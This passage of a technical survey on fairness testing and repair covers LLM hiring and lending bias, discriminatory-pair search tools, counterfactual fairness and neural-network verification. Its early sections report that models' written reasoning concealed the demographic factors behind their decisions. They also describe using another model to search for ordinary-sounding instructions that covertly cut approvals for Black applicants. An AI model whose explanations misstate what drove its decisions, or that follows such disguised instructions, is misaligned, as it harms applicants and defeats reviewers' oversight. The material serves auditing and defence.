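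These instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero when the models had little other context. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Adding details about Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

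Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases were not the cause.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions about 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or sex. Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias. When anonymous résumés mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university or at a mostly White one, several models favoured the candidates from historically Black universities.

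These results are for models from 2025 and résumés without detailed job descriptions. An employer should repeat the test on its current model, with the full prompt and documents it uses.

When a model writes free text instead of answering yes or no, one pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias because the wording varies at random. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) generate hundreds of continuations for prompts that differ only in names or similar words, and compare the probabilities of different wordings. For example, if a model uses a male pronoun 70% of the time in one context and 50% in another, 200 outputs from each are enough to measure the gap to within about 9 percentage points.

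### Editing out race and sex

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal activations, which requires access to the weights. They tested this on four open models, using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios to find directions for race and sex. At each layer, the method works as follows:

1. It averages the activations for each group, such as scenarios about Black people and scenarios about White people.
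2. It subtracts one average from the other, divides each component by its standard deviation, and scales the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. It measures how far each group's average lies along u and takes the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, it moves every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the two averages lie at 1 and 3 along u, then b is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8 and one at 1.3 moves forward by 0.7, so both end up at 2. The rest of each activation stays the same.

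In the realistic tests, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked for the university affiliations, even though the directions came from scenarios that stated or implied race in other ways. This suggests that much of the universities' effect comes from race rather than something like prestige.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown little bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Moving activations to zero along u instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit removes only one direction for each attribute, so a model could still encode race in other ways, and the developer has to repeat the matched-name test afterwards.

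### Even outputs with an internal racial signal

A model can pass a matched-name test and still distinguish between racial groups internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Twenty-two pairs were discriminatory, but they almost cancelled out, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

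Tripathy and Buckmann then measured the average difference between the activations for Black and White names. It grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. In the middle layers, the largest shift towards the Black average turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for rejected applicants with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals.

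This shows that the model can respond to the signal, but not that it does so in normal use. The average difference is about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produces a very large disturbance. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions. But these differences are also much smaller, so the same multiplier produces a smaller disturbance. Comparing disturbances of equal size would give better evidence of whether race matters.

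The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the push worked best on approved applicants with Black names, and in Llama-3.1 8B it didn't reliably change decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that Gemma-3 favoured Black job candidates in realistic contexts, so the Gemma-3 result here doesn't mean that the model always disadvantages Black people. The effect of race therefore has to be measured separately for each model and task.

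Tripathy and Buckmann also had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without explicitly asking for racial bias. On 500 new pairs, the best instructions from four searches produced these approval rates:

| Search | White names | Black names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

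The instructions from the first two searches told the model to consider the applicant's name, so a careful reviewer might have noticed them. The instructions from the other two searches did not mention names and had much smaller effects, but those from the third still halved the approval rate for Black names relative to White ones, even though they sound like ordinary lending criteria. A lender should therefore repeat the matched-name test whenever someone changes the model's instructions.

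## Judging what a discovered input shows

A discriminatory pair proves that a network's decision can depend on a protected attribute, but not that the network will treat any real person unfairly. Suppose a search on a lending network finds a 19-year-old widow with 20 years of work experience who would get the loan if her record said "male". The network has a flaw, but no such applicant can exist. A tester who wants to use a pair as evidence should first check that both records could belong to real people and that they make a fair comparison. The tester then has to find out how common and how serious such cases are.

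### Could such a person exist?

The gradient tools keep each value within its permitted range but don't check whether the values fit together. A search can lower someone's age to 17 and leave a doctorate in place. Testers can reject many impossible records with simple rules, such as a minimum age for each level of education. But someone has to write these rules for every dataset, and they don't catch combinations that are possible but extremely rare.

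Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, describe a tool that avoids many unrealistic records. The tool, LIMI, uses a generator like the face generators in the previous section, but trained on the real table data to turn latent codes into realistic records. LIMI then searches among the codes:

1. It draws a million random codes, turns each into a record, and notes the network's decision and confidence.
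2. It keeps the codes whose records get a decision with more than 70% confidence. From these, it fits a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, between the codes of accepted and refused records.
3. It moves each code z straight to that boundary. If w has length 1, the new code is z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
4. It also takes a point 0.3 to either side of z₀, because the network's real boundary is not flat. It turns these three codes into records and runs the flip test on them until one fails.

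For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (3, 1), then w·z + b = 1.6, and z₀ = (3, 1) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28). This single calculation replaces the repeated gradient steps of tools such as ADF, and it doesn't need the network's weights.

On average, LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory inputs as six earlier tools and worked 8.71 times as fast. Xiao and colleagues also scored how closely each tool's discriminatory inputs matched the real data in the distribution of each column and the relationships between columns. On the Adult census data, LIMI scored 81% to 82%, the three gradient tools 63% to 67%, and the three earlier black-box tools 41% to 51%.

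The score describes a whole set of records, so a set with a high score can still contain records of people who could not exist. LIMI also generates only one record of each pair and makes the other by changing the protected attribute. This can turn a realistic record of a man into a record of a woman whose household role is "husband".

### Is the twin right?

If a tester changes only the age in a 60-year-old's record to 25, the new record may describe a 25-year-old widow with 40 years of work experience. The odd combination, rather than age itself, could then cause a different decision. The network has probably never trained on a similar record, so its output is close to arbitrary.

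*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes "husband" to "wife" when it changes the person's sex, which is easy to justify because sex determines which word applies. Deciding what to do is harder for attributes that the protected attribute influences but does not determine, such as marital status when the protected attribute is age.

#### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, answer this with a causal model, a set of equations that state how each attribute depends on others. A decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair for a person with protected attribute a and other attributes x if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

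P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for the background factors that the protected attribute does not influence. A←a′ means setting the protected attribute to a′ and letting everything that depends on it change too.

A simulated hiring program that Akash and colleagues use shows the difference from the flip test. The program hires anyone whose college rank is at most 5 (lower is better) or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. It never receives the applicant's ethnicity, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank.

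For example, an applicant from that group with a college rank of 21 and 13 years of experience has a difference of −8, so the program rejects them. Without the added 5, their rank would have been 16 and the difference −3, and the program would have hired them. The decision is therefore counterfactually unfair, although the program passes every flip test on ethnicity. Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 (7.5%) would get a different decision in the counterfactual.

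The simulation's equations are known, but with real data people have to assume them, and two causal models can fit the same records equally well while implying different twins. People who agree on the causes can still disagree about fairness. An employer might argue that college rank measures skills the job requires, whatever influenced it. That defence fails under Kusner and colleagues' definition, which counts every route from the protected attribute to the decision, whereas the flip test counts only the direct route.

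#### Letting a linked attribute vary

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, use causal reasoning more modestly, to improve the search. Their method, CausalFT, estimates a causal graph from the training data. It then takes the unprotected attributes that the protected one directly influences and picks the one that, together with the protected attribute, has the largest estimated joint effect on the label. When the protected attribute is age in the Adult data, the method can pick marital status.

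CausalFT starts its search from pairs that may differ in both attributes, and keeps both fixed while it changes the rest. At the end, if a record's pair doesn't meet the ordinary definition, CausalFT looks in the real test data for a new partner that differs only in the protected attribute. The reported pairs are therefore still flip-test failures, although pairing with real data makes them more realistic.

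Du and Chen added CausalFT to six search tools and measured both discriminatory inputs and gaps between groups. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%), though the gains were often small. For sex in the Adult data, the share of generated records that were discriminatory rose from 27.2% to 28.4% with ADF and from 32.5% to 36.1% with NeuronFair, but fell from 30.8% to 30.1% with EIDIG.

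The estimated graph would be a poor basis for constructing twins. In the graph for the Adult dataset, age influences sex through marital status, which can't be right. A wrong graph can still help a search find useful attributes, but a counterfactual twin built from it would have the wrong attributes.

#### Objections to flipping race or sex

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that a correct twin exists. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that a person's other social characteristics partly make up what it is to belong to a sex in a given society, rather than being caused by sex as a separate property. On this view, a tester who changes someone's sex and keeps everything else the same has not isolated sex. A more detailed causal model doesn't help, because the relationship isn't causal. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar objection to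 experiments on racial discrimination in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019).

For example, several language models in the previous section favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university. If belonging to such a group is part of what being Black means in the United States, it makes little sense to ask how a model would have treated the same person, with the same membership, if they were White.

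The objection is much stronger against counterfactual fairness than against the flip test. A tester can change the entry for sex in a network's input without any theory of what sex is. If the decision changes, the network uses that entry, which breaks any rule against using it. The tester can't conclude that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been born male, so a report on a discriminatory pair should claim only that the network uses the entry and breaks the rule.

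### Networks that never receive the protected attribute

As the hiring program shows, the flip test's main weakness is that a network passes automatically if it never receives the protected attribute. A developer could delete the sex column, run every tool in the earlier sections, and report zero failures for a network that infers sex from occupation and working hours.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) propose a test for this situation in *fAux*. The tester trains a second, auxiliary model h to predict the protected attribute from the inputs that the tested network f receives, then compares the two models' input gradients. To a first approximation, the smallest change to a record that raises h's output by one unit is ∇h/‖∇h‖². That change alters f's output by

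(∇f · ∇h) / ‖∇h‖²

Suppose that at some record the auxiliary model h has the gradient (0.4, 0.2) and the network f has the gradient (0.3, 0.1). Their dot product divided by the squared length of h's gradient is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7, so changes that make the person look more like a member of one group also strongly raise the score. If f's gradient were (−0.1, 0.2), the result would be zero, and a small change along h's gradient would barely affect the score. The test doesn't require constructing a twin, so it can't produce impossible people.

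The tester still needs records that include the protected attribute to train the auxiliary model. If that model predicts poorly, its gradient is an unreliable guide to real proxies. A high value can come from an unjustified proxy or from a relevant qualification that is more common in one group. For each person flagged by a high value, someone therefore has to examine which inputs produced the alignment and whether the job or loan justifies their use. The group statistics described earlier are a useful second check because they can reveal unequal results whatever inputs the network receives.

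### From a number of pairs to a rate

Papers on search tools usually report how many discriminatory inputs each tool found. This number measures the search more than the network. Xiao and colleagues ran seven tools for up to an hour each on one network trained on the Adult dataset. With sex as the protected attribute, SG found 1,806 discriminatory inputs and LIMI found 86,065. Many of the inputs a search finds are close copies, because the local phase makes small changes to earlier successes, so a thousand of them may come from a single flaw.

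The share of generated records that fail the flip test has the same problem, because the tools are designed to search where failures are likely. When Du and Chen tested the same kind of Adult network for sex bias without CausalFT, this share ranged from 22.6% with SG to 32.5% with NeuronFair.

To estimate a rate, the tester has to choose records at random from a stated population and run the flip test on each without any search. The choice of population can change the answer a great deal. Xiao and colleagues measured the failure rate both for records with random values and for the real records in each dataset. Their results, in per cent, were:

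| Dataset and protected attribute | Random records | Real records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, race | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| Adult, age | 10.7 | 26.9 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| German Credit, sex | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| Medical survey, sex | 7.8 | 11.7 |

On the Adult dataset, random records would have understated the failure rate by more than half. Most random records are unlike the people in the data (one might describe a teenage widow with a doctorate), and this network was less likely to fail on them. A tester who wants to know how many applicants the flaw affects should therefore sample real, recent applicants.

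The interval formula given earlier also applies here. If 163 of 1,000 applicants fail, the rate is 16.3%, plus or minus 2.3 points. If none of n applicants fails, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. A rate just under that limit could still affect hundreds of people a year at a large lender. A gradient search can find failures that the random sample missed, although it can't measure how common they are.

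Failure rates for different attributes are hard to compare. A record fails on age if any of eight other age bands changes the decision, while sex usually has only one alternative value in these datasets. A higher rate for age may partly reflect more chances to fail.

### How bad the worst cases are

Every changed decision counts equally toward a failure rate, whether the person's chance of approval moves from 49% to 51% or from 10% to 90%.

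The DICE tool measures severity by the number of distinct scores a person gets across all protected values. Monjezi and colleagues give an example with 16 versions of each person, grouped by score. One person's versions form four groups of four, and another's form groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The base-2 logarithm of the number of groups is 2.0 bits for the first person and 2.3 for the second. Shannon entropy, which also accounts for group sizes, reverses the order, giving 2.0 and 1.875. Neither measure shows how far apart the scores are.

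Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, measure that distance directly. For each person, they subtract the network's score from the score the person would get with the other value of the protected attribute. A positive result means that the person would do better in the other group. They then study the largest results with the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict extreme floods:

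1. They run the flip on all available records from one group and rank the changes in score.
2. They check whether the tail of the ranking is thin enough to extrapolate. For the k largest changes, the standard deviation divided by the mean must stay below 1 + 1/(4k), for every k from 10 to 50.
3. If the check fails, a generator adds realistic records and they try again.
4. They fit an extreme value distribution to the 50 largest changes, and use it to estimate the worst change to expect in a given number of future decisions.

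Their main example is an Adult network with race as the protected attribute. On average, changing a Black person's race to White raised the score by 0.03, and changing a White person's race to Black lowered it by 0.04. These averages look small, but the extremes were much larger. Monjezi and colleagues then trained a new version with exponentiated gradient, the constraint method described earlier. The average gap in error rates fell from 0.05 to 0.02, at a cost of 2% in accuracy. The extreme changes moved the other way:

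| | White people, before | Black people, before | White people, after | Black people, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical extreme change in score | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Worst change expected in 2,000 decisions | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

After mitigation, some people's scores depended almost entirely on the race in their record. This may be partly because exponentiated gradient tends to learn a separate threshold for each group when it has access to the protected attribute. White people who score between the two thresholds would then do far better if their records listed them as Black. Separate thresholds don't explain the large changes for Black people, so there must also be another cause.

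Across four common mitigation methods and 40 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, discrimination in the extremes increased in 35% of cases, though the result depended heavily on the method. STEALTH, which replaces the model with a simpler surrogate, increased it in only 10% of cases, while exponentiated gradient significantly reduced it in only 15 of 40 cases.

The 35% figure refers to the gap between the two groups' extremes, not the size of those extremes. In the census example, the gap fell from 0.13 to less than 0.1, so the mitigation helped by this measure, even though the worst cases became much worse for both groups. A developer should report each group's extreme change as well as the difference between them.

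The method gave a usable fit in 76 of 80 cases, but the resulting limit on how much a score can change isn't always useful. For Black people in the original census network, the fitted limit is about 1.28, although no score can change by more than 1. The extrapolation also assumes that future applicants resemble the sampled ones, and that changing only the protected attribute produces a valid comparison. The method can't test a network that never receives that attribute.

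### Finding the cause

Once a pair has passed these checks, the developer needs to know whether the problem comes from the data or from the training. In the DICE paper, Monjezi and colleagues suggest finding the layer that contributes most to the discrimination. They take the input layer as a sign of bias in the training data, and an inner layer as a possible sign of poor training. The layer is weak evidence of the cause, because training on biased labels changes the weights in every layer.

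#### Tracing a decision to training labels

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, test the influence of labels more directly. They change a few labels in the training data, retrain the network, and check whether the decision for one person changes. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels to change from 10,000 records.

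They therefore rank the training records by two estimates of influence. The first replaces the network with a linear regression, for which the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

y = Σ zᵢyᵢ

Changing label yᵢ from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by exactly zᵢ. If someone scores 0.53, the cut-off is 0.50 and one record has zᵢ = 0.04, changing that record's label from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 0.49 and reverses the decision. The second estimate is the share of neurons that are either active for both the person and the training record or inactive for both, with more weight on later layers. Kim and colleagues rank the labels by the average of the two estimates and start with the highest.

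On four larger datasets, changing at most 0.1% of the labels reversed the decision for between 9% and 22% of the people tested, with the highest rate on Adult (44 of 200 people). Changing randomly chosen labels reversed the decision for at most 7.5%. On German Credit, changing one label was enough to reverse the decision for 38 of 182 people, and the method found all 38.

This shows that a decision depends on very few labels, not that those labels are wrong. The developer has to look at the records and ask whether, for example, a loan officer had a good reason to refuse those women. The method can limit its changes to people from the same protected group with the same outcome, which narrows that review. Retraining several times on the original labels with different random starting weights is also a useful check. If the decision changes anyway, the person is close to the boundary and the labels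 explain little. Each Adult case took more than three minutes on a small network, so the method suits a complaint about one decision better than a survey of thousands.

#### Summarising many pairs as rules

A developer with thousands of pairs needs to know what the unfair ones have in common. Akash and colleagues label each pair of twins as fair if both get the same decision and as unfair if they don't. They then train a decision tree to predict this label. Each branch that ends mostly in unfair pairs becomes a rule. They judge a rule by its confidence, the share of matching pairs that are unfair, and by its coverage, the share of all unfair pairs that it matches.

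In the hiring example, 97 rules covered 98% of the 2,250 unfair pairs. One rule covered 301 pairs in which the applicant has a college rank between about 15 and 17 and between 12 and 15 years of experience, and the twin has a rank between about 18 and 23. The pair in the earlier example fits this rule if the applicant is the version with a rank of 16 and the twin is the version with a rank of 21. The rule makes the cause easy to find, because it shows that the decision changes when ethnicity changes the college rank.

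The method worked well on five of the six simple programs that Akash and colleagues tested. On the sixth, which made partly random decisions, only 64% of the pairs that the tree classified as unfair were actually unfair, and the tree missed almost half of the unfair pairs. Such a program can treat twins differently by chance, which no rule about the applicants can predict.

Akash and colleagues also use the rules as guardrails. When a new applicant matches a rule, the program withholds its decision and passes the case to a person. This cut the number of unfair pairs in the hiring example from 2,250 to 2, and by 40% to 70% in neural networks trained on Adult and Bank Marketing. The reduction is partly automatic, because the program can't decide unfairly when it makes no decision, so a rule that matched everyone would leave no unfair pairs. Evaluating the guardrails therefore requires knowing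 how many other applicants the rules send for review, and whether the reviewers treat the applicants they see more fairly than the network did.

### What a pair from the Adult data can show

Many of the pairs in these papers come from the Adult dataset. A network trained on Adult only estimates incomes, so a woman whose predicted income rises when her recorded sex is changed to "male" has not been denied a loan or a job. Such a pair is good evidence that a search tool works, but much weaker evidence of how a lender's or employer's network would behave.

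*Retiring Adult* makes a more specific criticism of the $50,000 threshold. So few Black people and women in the data earned more than this that a model could predict a low income for all of them, missing every high earner, and still be right almost nine times out of ten. The researchers rebuilt a close match to the dataset with exact incomes so that they could move the threshold. When they moved it, the size of the gaps between groups and the apparent value of different mitigation methods both changed substantially.

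Discriminatory pairs should be at least as sensitive to this choice, because the two inputs in each pair lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and changing the threshold changes the boundary the network learns. A pair found with a threshold of $50,000 may get identical decisions from a network trained with a threshold of $40,000. The paper offers newer and much larger census datasets as replacements, including the income and health insurance tasks that Cruz and Hardt used. Gaps measured on these datasets also vary between US states, so a developer still has to repeat the tests on data from the place where the network will be used.

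## Repairing the network and proving the repair

The inputs that reveal a flaw in a network can also help to repair it. Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of the discriminatory inputs generated by their gradient search, ADF, to the training data and retrained the network. These inputs are artificial, so nobody knows their correct labels. ADF and its successor EIDIG label them by majority vote of several models (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025, *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*). Ma, Tian and colleagues followed the same procedure, with a logistic regression, a support vector classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network as voters. Their networks' F1-score, a measure of accuracy, stayed the same after retraining.

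Models trained on the same biased records can share the same bias, so the vote can be biased too. Suppose most of them predict a high income for a record marked "male" and a low income for its twin marked "female". If the developer labels each twin by a separate vote, retraining reinforces the difference it should remove. The developer can prevent this by giving both twins the label with the most votes across the pair.

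To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues drew a large random sample of possible records and calculated the share that failed the flip test. They also retrained networks on inputs from AEQUITAS and SG. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | After, AEQUITAS | After, SG | After, ADF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, age | 10.88 | 4.03 | 2.41 | 2.26 |
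| Adult, race | 9.75 | 7.05 | 6.89 | 6.15 |
| Adult, sex | 3.14 | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.60 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.19 |
| German Credit, age | 27.93 | 13.91 | 13.19 | 12.05 |
| German Credit, sex | 7.68 | 4.58 | 4.66 | 3.93 |

ADF's inputs reduced the rate by 57.2% on average, compared with 49.1% for SG and 45.1% for AEQUITAS. ADF had found 25 times as many inputs as AEQUITAS, so the extra inputs brought only a modest further reduction. The rates were also measured on random records, so they may be too low for real applicants, as rates for random records were in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

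Because random words don't form a comment, Zhang and colleagues evaluated their text networks differently, using a separate set of discriminatory comments that they generated from the test data. The retrained network treated 60.2% of these comments fairly on average. This measures how many old failures retraining fixed, but not whether it created new ones elsewhere.

### Searching during training

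One way to deal with new failures is to look for them at every step of training, as Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) do with SenSR, the method in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. SenSR requires a distance between people, as does the definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues. The developer chooses sensitive directions, such as the sex column, and differences along them don't count toward the distance. If the first of two inputs is sensitive, the records (1, 2) and (5, 2.5) are 0.5 apart, because the difference of 4 in the first input is left out.

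Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a small batch of records.
2. For each record xᵢ with label yᵢ, it uses gradients to look for the altered record x with the highest value of ℓ(x, yᵢ) − λd²(x, xᵢ), where ℓ is the loss and d is the fair distance.
3. It raises λ if the altered records have moved further than a set budget on average, and lowers it if they have moved less.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered records, which keep their original labels.

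Suppose λ is 2. Changing the sex in a woman's record raises the loss to 1.1 and moves the record a distance of 0, so the value is 1.1. Changing her occupation raises the loss to 1.5 but moves the record a distance of 0.6, so the value is 1.5 − 2 × 0.6² = 0.78. The program trains on the version with the changed sex because its value is higher.

For the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues used three sensitive directions. Two were the sex and race columns. The third came from a logistic regression that predicts sex from the other columns, so SenSR also discourages the network from using proxies that a linear model can detect. They compared it with ordinary training, with deleting the three directions from the data, and with adversarial debiasing. The results, in per cent, were:

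| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same decision as "husband" and "wife" | Same decision for every sex and race | Gap between the sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 17.9 |
| Directions deleted | 82.7 | 86.8 | 100 | 14.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 | 80.7 | 84.1 | 8.2 |
| SenSR | 78.9 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 6.8 |

The last column combines the differences between men and women in the share of correct predictions for each label. SenSR did best on this measure and on the husband and wife test, but it lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gap between the sexes but made more people's decisions depend on their recorded sex, race or household role. The conflict between group criteria and the flip test, seen earlier in a simulated example, also occurs in real data.

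SenSR comes with a statistical guarantee. If an auditor who stays within the distance budget can barely raise the average loss on the training sample, the same will probably hold for new people, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The guarantee covers only the average, so individual discriminatory pairs can remain. In the experiment, 6.6% of people still got a different decision when "husband" was changed to "wife".

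The choice of sensitive directions can also be too narrow. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to rate words as positive or negative and wanted it to rate all personal names alike. With directions from a long list of baby names, the gap in scores between typically White and typically Black names fell from 7.01 to 0.30. With directions from the 94 test names themselves, it fell to 0.11. But the gap between a sentence about Italian food and the same sentence about Mexican food was 0.23 with the long list and 1.11 with the test names, so the narrower list generalised less well.

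### Penalising different scores for twins

When a developer can write out the twins in advance, there is no need to search for them. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started with a network that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the loss:

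Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x′ is the comment x with its identity words randomly swapped for others, and g is the network's score before it becomes a probability. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of 3.9 and 2% to −3.9, so this pair adds 7.8λ to the loss. The ordinary loss on the first sentence, whose correct label is "not toxic", is 3.9. With λ = 1, the penalty for the difference between the two sentences' scores is therefore twice the ordinary loss on the first.

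Garg and colleagues trained networks on Wikipedia comments with 35 identity words and held back others for testing. They compared the penalty with two simpler methods. One replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, and the other adds the twins to the training data with the original label. The average difference between twins in the predicted chance of toxicity, for comments that are not toxic, was as follows, in percentage points:

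| Method | Words used in training | Held-back words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Twins added to the data | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

Adding twins to the data barely reduced the difference, while penalising the difference directly almost removed it. None of the methods reduced it much for words missing from the list, so the developer has to keep the list complete and up to date.

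A harder problem is that some twins deserve different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." With λ = 5, the network missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. For 27 of them, one researcher judged that swapping the identity word would change whether the comment was toxic. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve this, because the network still learned to treat the identity words as nearly interchangeable everywhere. A moderation team using the method should therefore check separately whether it still catches abuse aimed at particular groups.

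### Changing selected neurons

A company that bought its network may not have the training data, and retraining can be expensive. Some repairs therefore change only the parts of the network that seem to cause the bias. Suppose one neuron outputs 1.0 for a man's record and 0.2 for an otherwise identical woman's record, and the next layer multiplies this output by 2. The neuron then adds 1.6 to the difference between their scores. Reducing the weight from 2 to 0.5 cuts this contribution to 0.4. Switching the neuron off removes the contribution, along with any useful information the neuron carried.

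*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools of this kind. CARE builds a causal model of how the neurons affect the output, identifies those responsible for unfairness and searches for better values for their parameters. RUNNER adjusts the neurons it selects by gradient descent, and IDNN isolates them. NeuFair uses a randomised search and aims at group fairness instead.

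Ma, Xuan and colleagues tested CARE on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The average share of records that failed the flip test dropped from 10.56% to 4.54%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points, but by less than one point for race in the Adult data and more than eight for age in the COMPAS data. A developer therefore can't assume that a small change to the network will have a small effect on its decisions.

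### Why a low failure rate is not proof

All these repairs can lower the measured failure rate and still leave discriminatory pairs. Huang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 9.33% in a network trained on the Adult data. Retraining with ADF's inputs lowered it to 2.61%, and retraining with inputs from two versions of EIDIG lowered it to 1.00% and 1.24%. They still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network.

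A network could contain discriminatory pairs even when its measured rate was zero. Four networks trained on the Bank Marketing data had no failures in 100 rounds of 100 random records, but the researchers found a discriminatory pair in each network.

#### Two copies in one network

Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, reduces the flip test to checking a single, larger network. This network joins two copies of the original that share the unprotected inputs n but have separate protected inputs, p and p′. It outputs 1 if the two copies disagree and 0 if they agree, so a discriminatory pair exists exactly when some valid input with p ≠ p′ makes it output 1.

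Only the first layer needs special treatment. Let W_P and W_N be the parts of the original first-layer weights that apply to the protected and unprotected inputs. The first-layer matrix of the joined network is then:

| | p | n | p′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | W_P | W_N | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | W_N | W_P |

The zeros prevent each copy from receiving the other's protected value. From the second layer until the final comparison, the two copies have no connections between them.

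The paper's small example has one protected input, x, and one unprotected input, y. The first hidden neuron computes x − y, so W_P is 1 and W_N is −1. In the joined network, this neuron becomes two neurons with weights (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), which compute x − y and x′ − y.

The neurons in this network are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. PyFair runs the network on one input and records which neurons are active, both as numbers and as formulas. It then asks a constraint solver for an input that would switch a neuron on or off:

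1. The search starts at x = 0, y = 5, x′ = 0. The first neuron computes −5, so it is inactive. The copies have identical inputs and agree.
2. The solver finds x = 1, y = 0, x′ = 2. The first neuron now computes 1 and is active, but the copies still agree.
3. The search continues through other combinations of active and inactive neurons. In the seventh round, the solver finds x = 1, y = 2, x′ = 0, and the copies disagree.

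The discriminatory pair is therefore (1, 2) and (0, 2). For this pair, the first neuron computes −1 in one copy and −2 in the other. Both become zero, so the disagreement must come from the other neurons.

PyFair took between 4.4 and 6.8 hours to find one pair in each retrained Adult network. ADF found 1,000 discriminatory inputs in just over a minute on another Adult network, so gradient search is the better tool for finding pairs. The solver is useful when no pairs exist, because it can prove this by ruling out disagreement for every possible combination of active neurons.

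### Verification

The main obstacle to such a proof is the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 30 neurons have about a billion combinations, and two copies of the network, with 60 neurons in total, have about 10¹⁸. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the solver still has to rule them out.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reduces the work by dividing the possible inputs into blocks and simplifying the network for each block. For example, suppose a block contains people who work at most 40 hours a week and have at least 8 years of education, and a neuron computes hours − 2 × education − 30. Its highest value is 40 − 16 − 30 = −6, so it always outputs zero in this block. The tool can remove the neuron without changing any decision, and each removal halves the number of combinations.

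If the problem is still too hard, Fairify can also remove neurons that were almost always inactive in simulations. Removing them can change some decisions, so the proof applies only to the simplified network. A developer who wants the guarantee has to use that network instead of the original.

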